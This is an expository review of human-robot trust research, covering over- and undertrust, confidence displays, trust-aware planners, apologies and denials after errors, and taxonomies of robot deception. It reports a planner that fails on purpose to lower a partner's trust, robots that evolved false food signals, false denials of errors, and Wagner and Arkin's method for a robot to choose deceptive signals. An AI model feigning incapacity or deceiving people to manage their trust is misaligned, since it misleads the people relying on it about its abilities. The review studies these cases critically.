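In a student project, *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, Kannan, Yu and colleagues tried to repeat Salem and colleagues' experiment with an added group whose robot made some mistakes and then improved. They found no significant difference in trust between the three groups (p = 0.101). Their group averages are all whole numbers or thirds, which suggests about three people per group, far too few to confirm or contradict the original result.

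Faults put people off robots more in screen-based studies. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* used an interactive storyboard and found that the size of a domestic robot's error was related to how much trust it lost. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide. Poor guidance lowered their reported trust by 53%, and their trust correlated strongly with their choice to use the robot (.745). Perhaps people find it easier to refuse a robot on a screen than one in the room, especially with researchers nearby.

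In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018), the humanoid robot iCub asked participants private questions of the kind con artists use to collect personal information. The robot then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt and, once they had won money, urged them to gamble it. Participants disclosed sensitive information, followed the robot's suggestions and gambled.

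Trusting iCub's clues was reasonable because they were good. But they justified only performance trust, whereas giving the robot private information or taking its advice on gambling requires moral trust. The result doesn't prove that the clues caused the gambling, since people who had just won money in a game might have gambled it anyway.

Another experiment, in Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, separates trust from obedience more clearly. A very humanlike robot used its authority to make people carry out socially inappropriate requests. Most participants realised the requests were wrong but eventually gave in, and they held the robot morally responsible. Trust in the robot's judgement was clearly not why they complied.

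### When people trust robots too little

To show undertrust, an experimenter needs someone who does a task worse than the robot, has had a fair chance to learn this, and still refuses its help. Few studies of robots meet all three conditions. In Wagner's simulations, a quarter of participants refused to follow a robot that had made no mistakes, and over half refused when a crowd was running the other way. But in the version described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), the two exits were equally far away, so people who refused were no worse off. In Verhagen and colleagues' rescue game, 22 of 80 people ignored the agent's first forecast, which was correct, but they had no track record by which to judge the agent.

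Some examples in earlier sections have the same problem. The people who took over from the self-driving car for fear of an electric shock trusted it too little only if they drove worse than it did. Nobody measured whether the soldiers who left the SWORD robot unused would have been safer using it.

The clearest evidence of undertrust comes from software. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money depending on accuracy. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

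The volunteers in the mock fire reacted to mistakes in almost the opposite way. One likely reason is that the forecasters had time to compare and an alternative they felt sure of, either their own judgement or another person's, while the volunteers were in an unfamiliar building filling with smoke, and few had noticed the sign. The same person could easily trust a robot too much in a smoky hallway and too little at a desk, so any claim that people overtrust or undertrust robots needs to specify what else they could do.

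### Showing confidence and past performance

Knowing when a robot is likely to be right could keep people from trusting it too much or too little. The robot's overall success rate is only a partial guide, because a rescuer needs to know how well it will do in the room she is about to enter.

In a flight simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an automated aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a display of its confidence that updated as they flew. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is good evidence of improved calibration, because both their beliefs and their behaviour moved closer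 to what the aid could do.

A similar display lowered trust in a simulated self-driving car. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers travel through snow and showed some of them a continuous measure of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. These drivers trusted the car less than the others, but they took control faster when they needed to and spent more time looking away from the road. This suggests that they relied on the car when it could handle the conditions and stepped in when it couldn't, rather than simply becoming more cautious.

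Neither the pilots' aid nor the simulated car was a robot teammate in the usual sense. Both displays also depend on the machine being able to estimate how likely it is to succeed. A gas sensor that has drifted may report incorrect danger levels with complete confidence, and displaying that confidence would make the rescuer's trust less accurate.

Past performance is simpler to show, but people don't always use it well. The volunteers in the mock fire followed the robot even though they had just seen it lose its way. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, many participants rejected a model that they had seen beat a human forecaster. It might be more useful to display the robot's record next to the person's own record on the same task, since the choice of which to rely on depends on how the two compare.

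### Explaining decisions

Explanations might help more, because they give people a reason they can judge. Nayyar and colleagues tested this in a simulated office. Participants recruited online first followed a robot that went in a figure of eight around some cubicles on the way to a meeting room. Then an emergency began, and a crowd ran to the left while the robot offered to lead the participants to the right. The researchers gave 240 people one of four messages, with 60 people per message. The comparison group, which got no message, came from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

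| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Asked them to follow | 22% |
| Asked them to follow because it was a robot | 25% |
| Asked them to follow because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| Asked them to follow because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The robot that claimed to know the closest exit attracted nearly four times as many followers as the one without a message, and about as many as the crowd did. Another robot gave the empty explanation "Because I am a robot", and 25% followed it, which was not significantly more than the 12% who followed the robot without a message. The message about the closest exit didn't attract significantly more followers than the empty explanation either. The safest comparison is between two groups from the same experiment, in which 44% followed the robot that claimed to know the closest exit and 22% followed the one that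 made a plain request (p = 0.018).

Giving a reason raised compliance with the robot but did not make trust in it better calibrated. All the participants had seen the same robot make the same mistakes, and its directions were no better when it explained them. The most persuasive message was false, because the two exits were equally distant. The explanation might also have raised compliance if the exit the robot recommended had been blocked.

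A longer explanation did not make people more likely to follow the robot. In a second experiment with 120 people, 39% followed a robot that described the emergency and its knowledge of the building at length, compared with 42% for the short message about the closest exit. Evacuation took 7.5 seconds longer with the long version. Nayyar and colleagues report this delay as highly significant (p = 0.004), but their test statistic (*t* = 2.04, 29 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p of about 0.05.

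Explanations improve calibration only if people follow the sound ones and reject the rest. An experiment could test this by having the robot give equally fluent reasons for good and bad directions, then counting how often people reject good directions and follow bad ones. Nayyar and colleagues warn that even empty or incorrect explanations may influence people.

### Lowering trust that is too high

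The mock fire included something close to an experiment in trust dampening. An experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and most of them must still have followed it despite this direct warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the only way the researchers found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency, and even that didn't work on everyone.

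The warning may have failed because people thought someone had since repaired the robot. It was working again when they opened the door, with its lights on and its arms moving. A visible error during the emergency was harder to dismiss because it concerned the decision they were about to make. The pilots' display had the same advantage because it showed the aid's confidence in the current flying conditions rather than its general reliability.

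These groups were too small to measure the effect of either method. The slides list five volunteers whose robot had stopped moving and six whose robot gave wrong directions in the emergency. A successful method must also stop people from following a bad robot without putting them off a good one, so the researchers would have needed to test the same warning on a good robot.

### Robots that plan around trust

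A robot's fixed warning or display is the same for everyone, although one partner may trust the robot too much and another too little. Some engineers instead have the robot estimate each partner's trust and choose its actions accordingly. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when an important fact, in this case the person's trust, is hidden.

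*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a motion planner that accounts for trust, for a robot whose human supervisor can take over. One part of its model describes how the supervisor's trust changes after each incident, depending on what the incident was, whether the robot handled it and whether the supervisor intervened. The other part gives the probability of a takeover at each level of trust. Trust is a score from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire, and the robot has to infer it from the supervisor's actions.

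Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust is either high or low and the robot starts out thinking each equally likely. A person with high trust takes over 10% of the time, and one with low trust takes over 60% of the time. If she lets the robot carry on, the probability that her trust is high becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69.

If she takes over, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.6 gives 0.14. The robot repeats the calculation after every incident, allowing for the incident's effect on her trust.

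Next, the robot considers how each possible action would affect her trust and the work that follows. Chen and colleagues, who built the robot arm from the previous section, tried this on a table-clearing task with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a physical robot. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports that the robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first.

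Another invented example shows why that order can help. The team scores 1 point if the robot clears a plastic bottle, 3 if it clears a wine glass, and nothing for an object its human partner takes over. The robot never drops anything. Its partner always lets it take the bottle. She lets it take the glass 30% of the time at first, but 70% of the time once she has seen it handle the bottle. Starting with the glass gives an average of 0.3 × 3 + 1 = 1.9 points. Starting with the bottle gives 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1. The partner trusted the robot too little, and the planner corrected that by giving her real evidence of its ability.

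The planner can also lower trust. Chen and colleagues found that their robot sometimes failed on purpose to adjust a person's trust and get the best performance from the team. They concluded that maximising trust does not always maximise performance.

For example, suppose the robot drops wine glasses 60% of the time, and that moving a glass safely earns 3 points while breaking one loses 9. Each attempt at the glass is then worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 9 = −4.2 points on average. The robot must reach for every object unless its partner stops it. She trusts it so much that she lets it take the glass 90% of the time, but if it drops the plastic bottle first, she lets it take the glass only 30% of the time.

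| What the robot does first | Points from bottle | Average from glass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the bottle | 1 | −3.78 | −2.78 |
| Drops the bottle on purpose | 0 | −1.26 | −1.26 |
| Clears the bottle and warns that it often drops glasses | 1 | −1.26 | −0.26 |

A robot that tried only to maximise trust would clear the bottle and get the worst result. Dropping the bottle on purpose is better, but an honest warning is better still if it lowers her trust by the same amount. So there is a reason to fail deliberately only if the robot cannot give a warning or if people would ignore one, as the mock fire suggests they might. But a robot that pretends to be clumsy with bottles misleads its partner about what it can do, and the numbers above don't account for how her trust would change if she found out.

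The method also depends on correctly inferring why people take over from the robot. They may do so because the stakes are high, even if they trust it. A planner that treated every takeover as a sign of low trust might then try to raise trust that was already appropriate. In the mock fire, all 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, so a planner couldn't have used their behaviour to distinguish those who trusted the robot from those who were being polite.

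*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) addresses part of this by having the partners also learn about each other's intentions and abilities. Its planner, which adjusted both partners' beliefs over several interactions, improved team performance and raised trust. Since performance improved too, the extra trust probably did no harm, but that doesn't establish that people ended up trusting the robot the right amount.

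### Stepping in only when trust is wrong

A simpler approach doesn't need a full model of trust. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could use its automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather, or inspect the roads themselves. If someone kept relying on the drone when they would have done better alone, the system inferred overtrust and showed a cue to reconsider. These simple cues significantly improved calibration when people were overtrusting. The method requires knowing how well both the person and the drone would do, which is easier in a simulation than in a damaged building.

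In "Adjust for Trust", Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted an AI assistant's explanations to the user's current trust. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with the on-screen assistant. It gave reasons for its advice when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, meaning following bad advice or rejecting good advice, by up to 38%, and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. The study counted both kinds of error, which Nayyar and colleagues' experiment did not.

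Forced pauses also reduced overreliance in Srinivasan and Thomason's study by giving people time to think. A doctor considering a diagnosis usually has time to pause, but someone in a smoky hallway may not, so the robot might have to lower that person's trust with a single gesture or a few words.

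## Can a robot win back trust after a mistake?

After a robot makes a mistake, its designers usually want its words to raise trust. Suppose the search robot reports a room clear, but the rescuer smells gas as soon as she opens the door. The error is honest, caused by a drifting sensor. Anything the robot then says to restore her trust is called trust repair. Researchers have mostly studied four kinds: apologies, explanations, denials and promises.

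### Four things a robot can say

Each of the four targets a different belief. An apology expresses regret and admits fault. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, describe it as a social ritual that shows respect to the person let down and improves her view of the one apologising. An explanation gives the cause of the error, so she can judge whether it is likely to recur. In a denial, the robot blames something else, which would leave her no reason to think worse of the robot. With a promise, the robot asks her to expect better work than she has just seen. In the Beta model, a believable explanation or denial would reduce the weight of the failure, while a robot making a promise would be asking her to set the running totals aside.

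The table shows how a robot worded each repair in a simulated warehouse experiment from Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022). The last three columns count earlier studies by the effect the repair had on trust, as reported in their *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022).

| Repair | Wording in the warehouse | Repaired trust | Did not repair it | Damaged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
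| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Why the results disagree

The review covers 22 studies, too few to rank the repairs. Some of their results would differ by chance even if apologies always worked equally well. If an apology raised trust by half a standard deviation, and each study compared 20 people who heard it with 20 who didn't, only about a third of the studies would find a statistically significant effect. The three successes and two failures could easily come from the same modest benefit, though the study that found harm is harder to explain.

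The studies also use "explanation" for very different messages. In its "explanation," the warehouse robot acknowledges the wrong serial number but doesn't say why it picked it. In a better example from Esterwood and Robert's review, a robot blames a missed object on uncalibrated sensors. A person can act on that information, for example by asking for the sensors to be checked.

The study in which a denial worked used audio recordings, while the one in which it failed used video. Esterwood and Robert suggest that the recordings left listeners more room to imagine another cause for the error. The severity of the error may matter too, since one study found that explanations helped less after more serious failures. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) gives differences between people, such as their experience and motivation, as another possible explanation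 for the mixed results.

Researchers disagree about what counts as repairing trust. Kox and colleagues concluded from an experiment that expressing regret was crucial, because trust rose significantly from its low point only in groups that heard it. *Having the Right Attitude* lists the same experiment among those in which apologies failed, because trust afterwards was no higher than in a group that received no attempt at repair.

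### Regret with a reason

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment, reported in *Trust repair in human‑agent teams*. They had 66 people, mostly students, play a game resembling a first-person shooter with an on-screen robot partner, which a hidden experimenter controlled. The robot first gave correct advice to take shelter. It then said it detected no enemies and advised moving on, but an enemy appeared. The robot admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. It also told some that it was really sorry, told others that it had been misled because the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon, and told a third group both.

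Average trust across all four groups fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale, then partly recovered to 4.44. The recovery was statistically significant in the group that heard both an expression of regret and the reason (p < .001) and borderline in the group that heard only the regret (p = .056). It was not significant in the group that heard only the reason (p = .142) or the group that heard neither (p = .199).

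However, trust had fallen further in the group that heard both messages than in the two groups that later heard only one, although all the groups had been treated identically up to that point. A group that happens to score unusually low will often score closer to the others next time, whatever it is told, so this group had an advantage. The group that heard both messages also ended with less trust than the group that heard neither. The experiment therefore gives some support to combining regret with a reason, but not enough to call regret crucial.

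Neither message affected how willing people were to follow the robot's next piece of advice. Across the whole sample, that willingness fell sharply after the error. The exact figures are doubtful, because the published averages include 6.09 on what the paper describes as a six-point scale. As in Verhagen and colleagues' rescue game, the next advice was to take shelter, which a cautious person might follow without much trust in the robot.

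In conversations afterwards, some participants said the explanation had reassured them, while others said it had made them suspicious of a system working near the limit of its abilities. Both reactions make sense. A robot that confuses enemies with allies because of their weapons may do it again, so an explanation that lowers trust for that reason makes it more accurate.

### When to apologise

In "Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair" (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner used a simulated evacuation to study whether the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust matters. According to Kox and colleagues, apologies in that experiment worked only when the robot made them as people next decided whether to trust it, not immediately after the error. But Esterwood and Robert's review cites the same experiment for the opposite conclusion, that prompt apologies work better than delayed ones.

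The account by Kox and colleagues is more plausible because it fits how evacuation experiments work. The robot first guides someone badly to a meeting room, and she has no decision to make about the robot until the alarm goes off. By then she may have forgotten that it apologized in the hallway, or may not connect the apology with her choice of exit. A message that comes with the alarm is directly relevant to that choice. This may also be why the earlier warning in the mock fire had so little effect.

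Kox and colleagues thought their result contradicted Robinette's, because their robot apologised soon after its error. But the robot gave its next advice soon after apologising, so the apology also came shortly before the next decision. To test which timing matters, an experimenter would need a long gap between the error and the next decision, with some people getting the apology at the start of the gap and others at the end.

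### Three mistakes in ten boxes

A robot that makes one mistake will probably make more. Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiments test repeated attempts to repair trust. In their 2023 experiment on beliefs about the robot's mind, they recruited 400 people online. A virtual robot picked ten boxes, and the participant approved or rejected each one by comparing serial numbers. The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each mistake, it apologised to one group of 80, denied the error to a second and promised a third that it would improve. With a fourth group it said nothing, and with a fifth it made no mistakes. The researchers replaced another 296 people who failed attention checks, so the results describe people who follow instructions unusually closely.

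Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot seemed of feelings such as joy or pain, and of planning and acting on intentions. The researchers measured how trust changed from before each mistake to after it. The table shows how much better that change was for each extra point in the rating for feelings.

| After each mistake, the robot | Difference in trust change per point of perceived feeling |
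|---|---|
| Apologised | +0.44 |
| Denied the error | +0.32 |
| Said nothing | +0.15 |
| Promised to do better | −0.01 |

Apologies worked better with people who thought the robot could feel. This makes sense, because an apology means little if the robot cannot feel regret. Esterwood and Robert draw the same conclusion about denials, but the evidence for that is weaker. People who attributed feelings to the robot also tended to lose less trust when it said nothing. This link between attributing feelings and losing less trust was significantly stronger after an apology than after silence (p = .025), but not significantly stronger after a denial than after silence (p = .147). Beliefs about the robot's intentions made no detectable difference to how well any repair worked, even though a promise would seem to depend on them.

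The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so people who saw feelings in the robot may have differed in other ways, such as liking robots more. Attitudes to robots do seem to matter. In *Having the Right Attitude*, an experiment with 100 people, the effect of a repair depended on how positively participants felt about working with robots, especially after the second mistake and most of all for promises. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* quotes Robert, after an experiment with 164 people, as saying that a repair's effectiveness can also depend on how human the robot looks.

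The best-known result comes from *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), a separate experiment with 240 people that compared all four repairs over three mistakes. None of the repairs ever fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). Esterwood advised that robots should master a new task before trying to repair trust.

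Repairs may still be useful after three mistakes, since a partial recovery may be better than none. In the 400-person experiment, apologies and denials kept helping through the third mistake among people who attributed a good deal of feeling to the robot. Full recovery may not be the right goal, though, since three mistakes are a good reason to trust a robot less.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that the mistakes may also have come too close together for trust to recover. The warehouse robot made an error on every third box, which left only two correct picks between errors. Their own experiment allowed more time between mistakes.

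### Explaining a refusal

In a study published in October 2025, Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a computer game about firefighting, 24 of them online. Players could put out some fires alone but needed a robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come. It told 19 players only that it was busy, and told the other 19 that it first had to help someone leave the building. For both groups, it returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points.

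| Robot's message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Needed to help someone else first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but the players who heard it trusted the robot significantly more by the end (p = .026). They may have needed to see the robot return and work well before they believed its reason. A single rating taken right after the refusal would have shown almost no benefit from explaining.

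The benefit was much smaller on the longer trust questionnaire. Scores fell by 6.35 points from start to end for players who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.79 for those who heard the explanation. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant (p = .047, against p = .090). But the falls differ by about half a point, which is no real evidence that the explanation protected trust on this measure. "I'm busy" is also a curt thing to say to someone facing a fire, so part of the difference in the ratings may be due to rudeness.

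This kind of refusal differs from an error because the robot had a good reason that the player couldn't see. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes misjudging a situation, such as failing to detect a threat, from choosing between a faster and a safer route. Once players knew why the robot had gone elsewhere, they had little left to forgive. A robot that errs because its gas sensor has drifted has no such reason, so nobody should expect an explanation of a real error to restore 98% of the lost trust.

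### Liking the robot, believing it works and using it again

Most of these experiments took place on screens, but *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, from December 2025, used a four-legged robot with an arm, a small display and a speaker. At Virginia Tech, 30 students built a wall of foam bricks with it. In one task it fetched a missing brick, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100 after each event.

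When the robot fetched bricks, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. When it counted them, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8, recovering 38%. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one as the annoyance passed. It also can't separate the effects of the face, the words and the request for another chance.

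On the individual questions in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication recovered to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. If the apology caused these changes, it made people feel better about dealing with the robot but did not convince most of them that it would fetch the next brick correctly.

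Other studies also suggest that apologies, explanations and promises may help moral trust more than performance trust. In Cameron and colleagues' study, an apology lowered people's ratings of a robot's performance but did not change how honest it seemed, while an explanation made the robot seem less deceitful but no more capable. Esterwood and Robert report that when a robot brought the wrong box, a promise improved people's views of its benevolence but not of its ability or integrity. An honest error, however, mainly gives people reason to doubt a robot's performance.

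People's willingness to use the robot again seemed to depend more on its record than on its apologies. After one failure and apology, 90% of the Virginia Tech participants would have given the robot another task. After a second failure and apology, only 63% would, although their average trust was less than 4 points lower than after the first apology. Some who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks were too many for construction work.

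Participants also disagreed about whether a robot should apologise. Some found human speech odd from a dog-like machine. Others said that on a noisy building site they would rather the robot fixed the mistake at once. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, the apology in the fetching task lowered trust further, though five people are far too few to generalise from.

### When an apology works too well

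In all these studies, a rise in trust counts as success, but whether the rise is good depends on how often the robot actually succeeds. The rescuer in the earlier example should send the robot down a corridor only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. After it fails, she estimates its success rate at 75% and searches both corridors herself. The robot apologises, her estimate rises to 85%, and she sends it again.

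The apology has helped if the robot's true success rate is 90%, but if the rate is 70%, she would have done better without it. She hears the same apology in both cases, so she can't use it to work out which robot she has.

Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot repairs trust effectively but cannot do the task any better, people will trust it when they shouldn't, which can put them in physical danger. They add that encouraging people to see feelings in a robot, so that its apologies work better, may itself be deceptive. The denial in their warehouse experiments carries a more direct risk. The robot had picked the wrong box, so anyone who believed the denial would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

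A robot's promise to do better is worth believing only if something has changed, such as a recalibrated sensor or new software. An explanation is more useful if the person can check it. Webb and colleagues suggest restoring only enough trust to continue working together, partly to avoid overtrust. The Virginia Tech researchers recommend that after two errors a robot stop relying on apologies and show its evidence, such as a photograph of the bricks it has counted. A worker could then count them herself, which would make it harder for an unreliable robot to win back her trust.

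## What counts as deception by a robot, and how does it come about?

The warehouse robot's denials were false, but the robot may not have lied. Esterwood and Robert had written the denials in advance, so if anyone meant to mislead the participants, it was the experimenters.

A search robot deceives a rescuer if someone has set it to understate danger, but not if it gives a false report because its gas sensor has drifted. She hears the same words in both cases, so she cannot tell error from deception by listening.

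### What "meant to mislead" can mean for a machine

Philosophers usually define deception partly by what the deceiver believes and intends. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), finds this definition awkward to apply to robots, because people disagree about whether robots have beliefs and intentions, and a robot may mislead people about whether it has them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, drop the requirement and focus on the person deceived, arguing that a robot can create false beliefs whether or not anyone intended it to. But a sensor that has drifted out of calibration can also create false beliefs, so a false belief alone does not distinguish deception from error.

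Danaher's own definition has three conditions. The robot sends a signal through speech, behaviour or appearance. The signal violates what people normally expect of such signals, usually because it is false or misleading. And the signal serves an ulterior purpose, which may be the robot's or someone else's. The drifted sensor doesn't meet the third condition because its error serves nobody's purpose. A true statement can meet all three. If the rescuer asks whether the basement is safe and the robot truthfully replies that the stairs are sound, to stop her from asking about the gas, it has deceived her.

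The ulterior purpose behind a robot's deception can come from its designer. Nayyar and colleagues had their simulated robot make a false claim about which exit was closest, and the robot had no goal of its own in making it.

Deception can also come from a goal in the robot's planning. The table-clearing robot built by Chen and colleagues sometimes failed on purpose because its planner had calculated that a failure would help the team, though nobody had instructed it to seem clumsy.

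Deception can even come from a learned pattern, without planning. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes work by Floreano and colleagues, who used artificial evolution to develop signalling in robots that looked for food. When the robots were genetically similar, they evolved cooperative signals. When they were dissimilar and selection favoured successful individuals over successful colonies, they evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. The false signals spread because robots that sent them did better, and the robots did not need any idea of what the others believed.

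An observer who cannot see inside the robot can look for an ulterior end by changing who gains from a false report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot wrongly reports 4% of rooms as clear when it has plenty of time and 20% when it is behind schedule. Simple drift would produce the same error rate in both cases. The observer would still have to rule out that the robot drives faster when it is late and so takes worse readings.

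### Three things a robot can mislead people about

Danaher divides robot deception by what the signal is about.

| Type | What the robot does | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Misleads someone about the world outside the robot | A search robot detects gas in a room and reports it clear |
| Hidden state deception | Conceals a capacity or internal state that it has | A stockroom robot turns its eyes away from a worker while another camera records her |
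| Superficial state deception | Suggests a capacity or internal state that it lacks | A carrying robot groans as if a heavy load hurt it |

The stockroom example adapts one that Danaher takes from Kaminsky and colleagues. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports on an experiment that placed the three types in medical, cleaning and retail work.

Hidden state deception and superficial state deception can occur separately. If the stockroom robot's eyes can see, it hides a camera but doesn't fake anything. A robot with painted eyes may seem to watch a worker it cannot see, but it hides nothing. Danaher objects to treating both as "dishonest" humanlike design, partly because he doubts that most displays of feeling are deceptive.

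Hidden state deception also requires a misleading signal. By Danaher's definition, a robot with an infrared sensor that nobody has asked about conceals the sensor only if it sends a signal that leads people to assume it has none. Turning its eyes away is such a signal, because people take it to mean that nobody is watching.

Some cases fit more than one type. The warehouse robot's denial was external state deception because it was about a box, but it also hid the robot's own error. A robot can also practise hidden state deception without speaking, as when it conceals an ability by dropping a plastic bottle on purpose.

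### Who is deceived, who benefits, and how

Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin classify robot deception differently in "A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and Its Benefits in HRI" (2013). They ask whether the robot deceives a human or something else, such as another robot, whether it does so for its own benefit or another's, and whether it deceives through its physical form or its behaviour. This gives eight combinations. A military robot that leaves a false trail for an enemy robot deceives a machine, for its own benefit, through its behaviour. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* discusses deceiving dementia patients to improve their chances of survival, an example of deception for another's benefit.

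Shim and Arkin's scheme distinguishes deceptions by who benefits, which Danaher's types do not. Under Danaher's types, a robot's false report that a room is clear is external state deception whether the robot makes it to finish on time or to keep a panicking rescuer from running into a worse room.

It can be hard to establish who benefits when a robot deceives. The stockroom robot gains nothing from its recordings, but its manufacturer might sell them. Danaher therefore recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who courts a woman through letters that another man presents as his own. If the signals serve the manufacturer's motives, a worker who decides that the robot is dishonest will complain about the wrong party.

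### A robot designed to deceive

Wagner and Arkin built a robot that could decide for itself when and how to deceive. In their running example, a valuable robot at a military base has to hide from attackers who are about to overrun the base. They use Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition covers deliberate lies as well as camouflage, such as a grasshopper that looks like rock and moss.

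The robot starts with an outcome matrix that contains payoffs for itself and for the individual it might deceive, whom Wagner and Arkin call the mark. It then checks two conditions. Its payoff must depend heavily on what the mark does, or it would gain little by influencing the mark. What is good for the mark must also be bad for the robot, or the robot could simply tell the truth. Wagner and Arkin score the agreement between the two sides' interests from −1 (completely opposed) to 1 (identical). Their robot judged deception worthwhile when dependence was above 0.49 and agreement was below −0.33.

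| Situation | Dependence | Agreement of interests | Does it warrant deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competition | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust (both gain if both cooperate) | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken (a safe choice or a risky one) | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the payoffs |

These results match common sense, but partly because of where the cut-offs are set. Raising the first from 0.49 to 0.51 would exclude pure competition, the most obvious case for deception. The published scores for the trust game and the game of chicken are also identical, so the test should give the same result for both.

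A robot that used this test would rarely deceive a teammate, since partners with a shared goal have little conflict. But teammates' goals can overlap only in part. For example, if designers reward a search robot for the number of rooms it clears per hour, it gains by skipping a check that the rescuer's life may depend on.

To see how much a robot could gain from deception, Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 outcome matrices with random payoffs. Only 19.1% met both conditions, but a simulated robot that deceived in those cases got a significantly higher total payoff than one that never did (p < 0.01), even when its deception worked only 80% of the time. This benefit was close to guaranteed because the simulation let the deceiver change the payoffs that the mark saw. The 19.1% also depends on how the computer drew the random payoffs, so it doesn't indicate how often a robot would gain from deception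 in real work.

### How the robot chose a false signal

Suppose the robot hides in the left of three corridors. The seeker gets 10 points for searching there and −10 for searching the centre or the right. The robot first calculates the false payoffs that the seeker should believe, by subtracting points from the left corridor and adding points to the others. With an adjustment of 20, the payoffs change from 10, −10 and −10 to −10, 10 and 10.

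The robot then predicts what the seeker would conclude from each false signal it could produce by leaving heat, sound or tracks in any corridor. In one of Wagner and Arkin's examples, all three signals point to the right corridor. The robot calculates that the seeker would put the chance that the hider is on the right at 93.1%, and at 3.45% for each of the other corridors. The seeker would then expect an average of 8.6 points from searching the right corridor and −9.3 from searching the left. The robot picks the signal whose predicted effect is closest to the intended beliefs, and must produce it before the seeker chooses a corridor.

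Which signal will deceive a seeker depends on what the seeker can sense. Tracks do not fool a seeker that can only hear, and coloured camouflage does not fool one that relies on infrared. Wagner and Arkin created eight kinds of seeker for a simulated game of hide-and-seek, one for each combination of vision, hearing and infrared. The hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered honestly.

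They also ran the game with physical robots, 20 times according to Georgia Tech. The hider knocked over markers to suggest that it had gone one way, then went another. It deceived the seeker in 75% of the runs. In the rest, the hider failed to knock over the right markers.

The 75% figure is weak evidence that the method worked. A seeker that ignored the markers and chose one of the three hiding places at random would look in the wrong place 67% of the time, and 20 runs are far too few to tell 75% from 67%. The explanation for the failures is better evidence, since it implies that the seeker went where the markers pointed.

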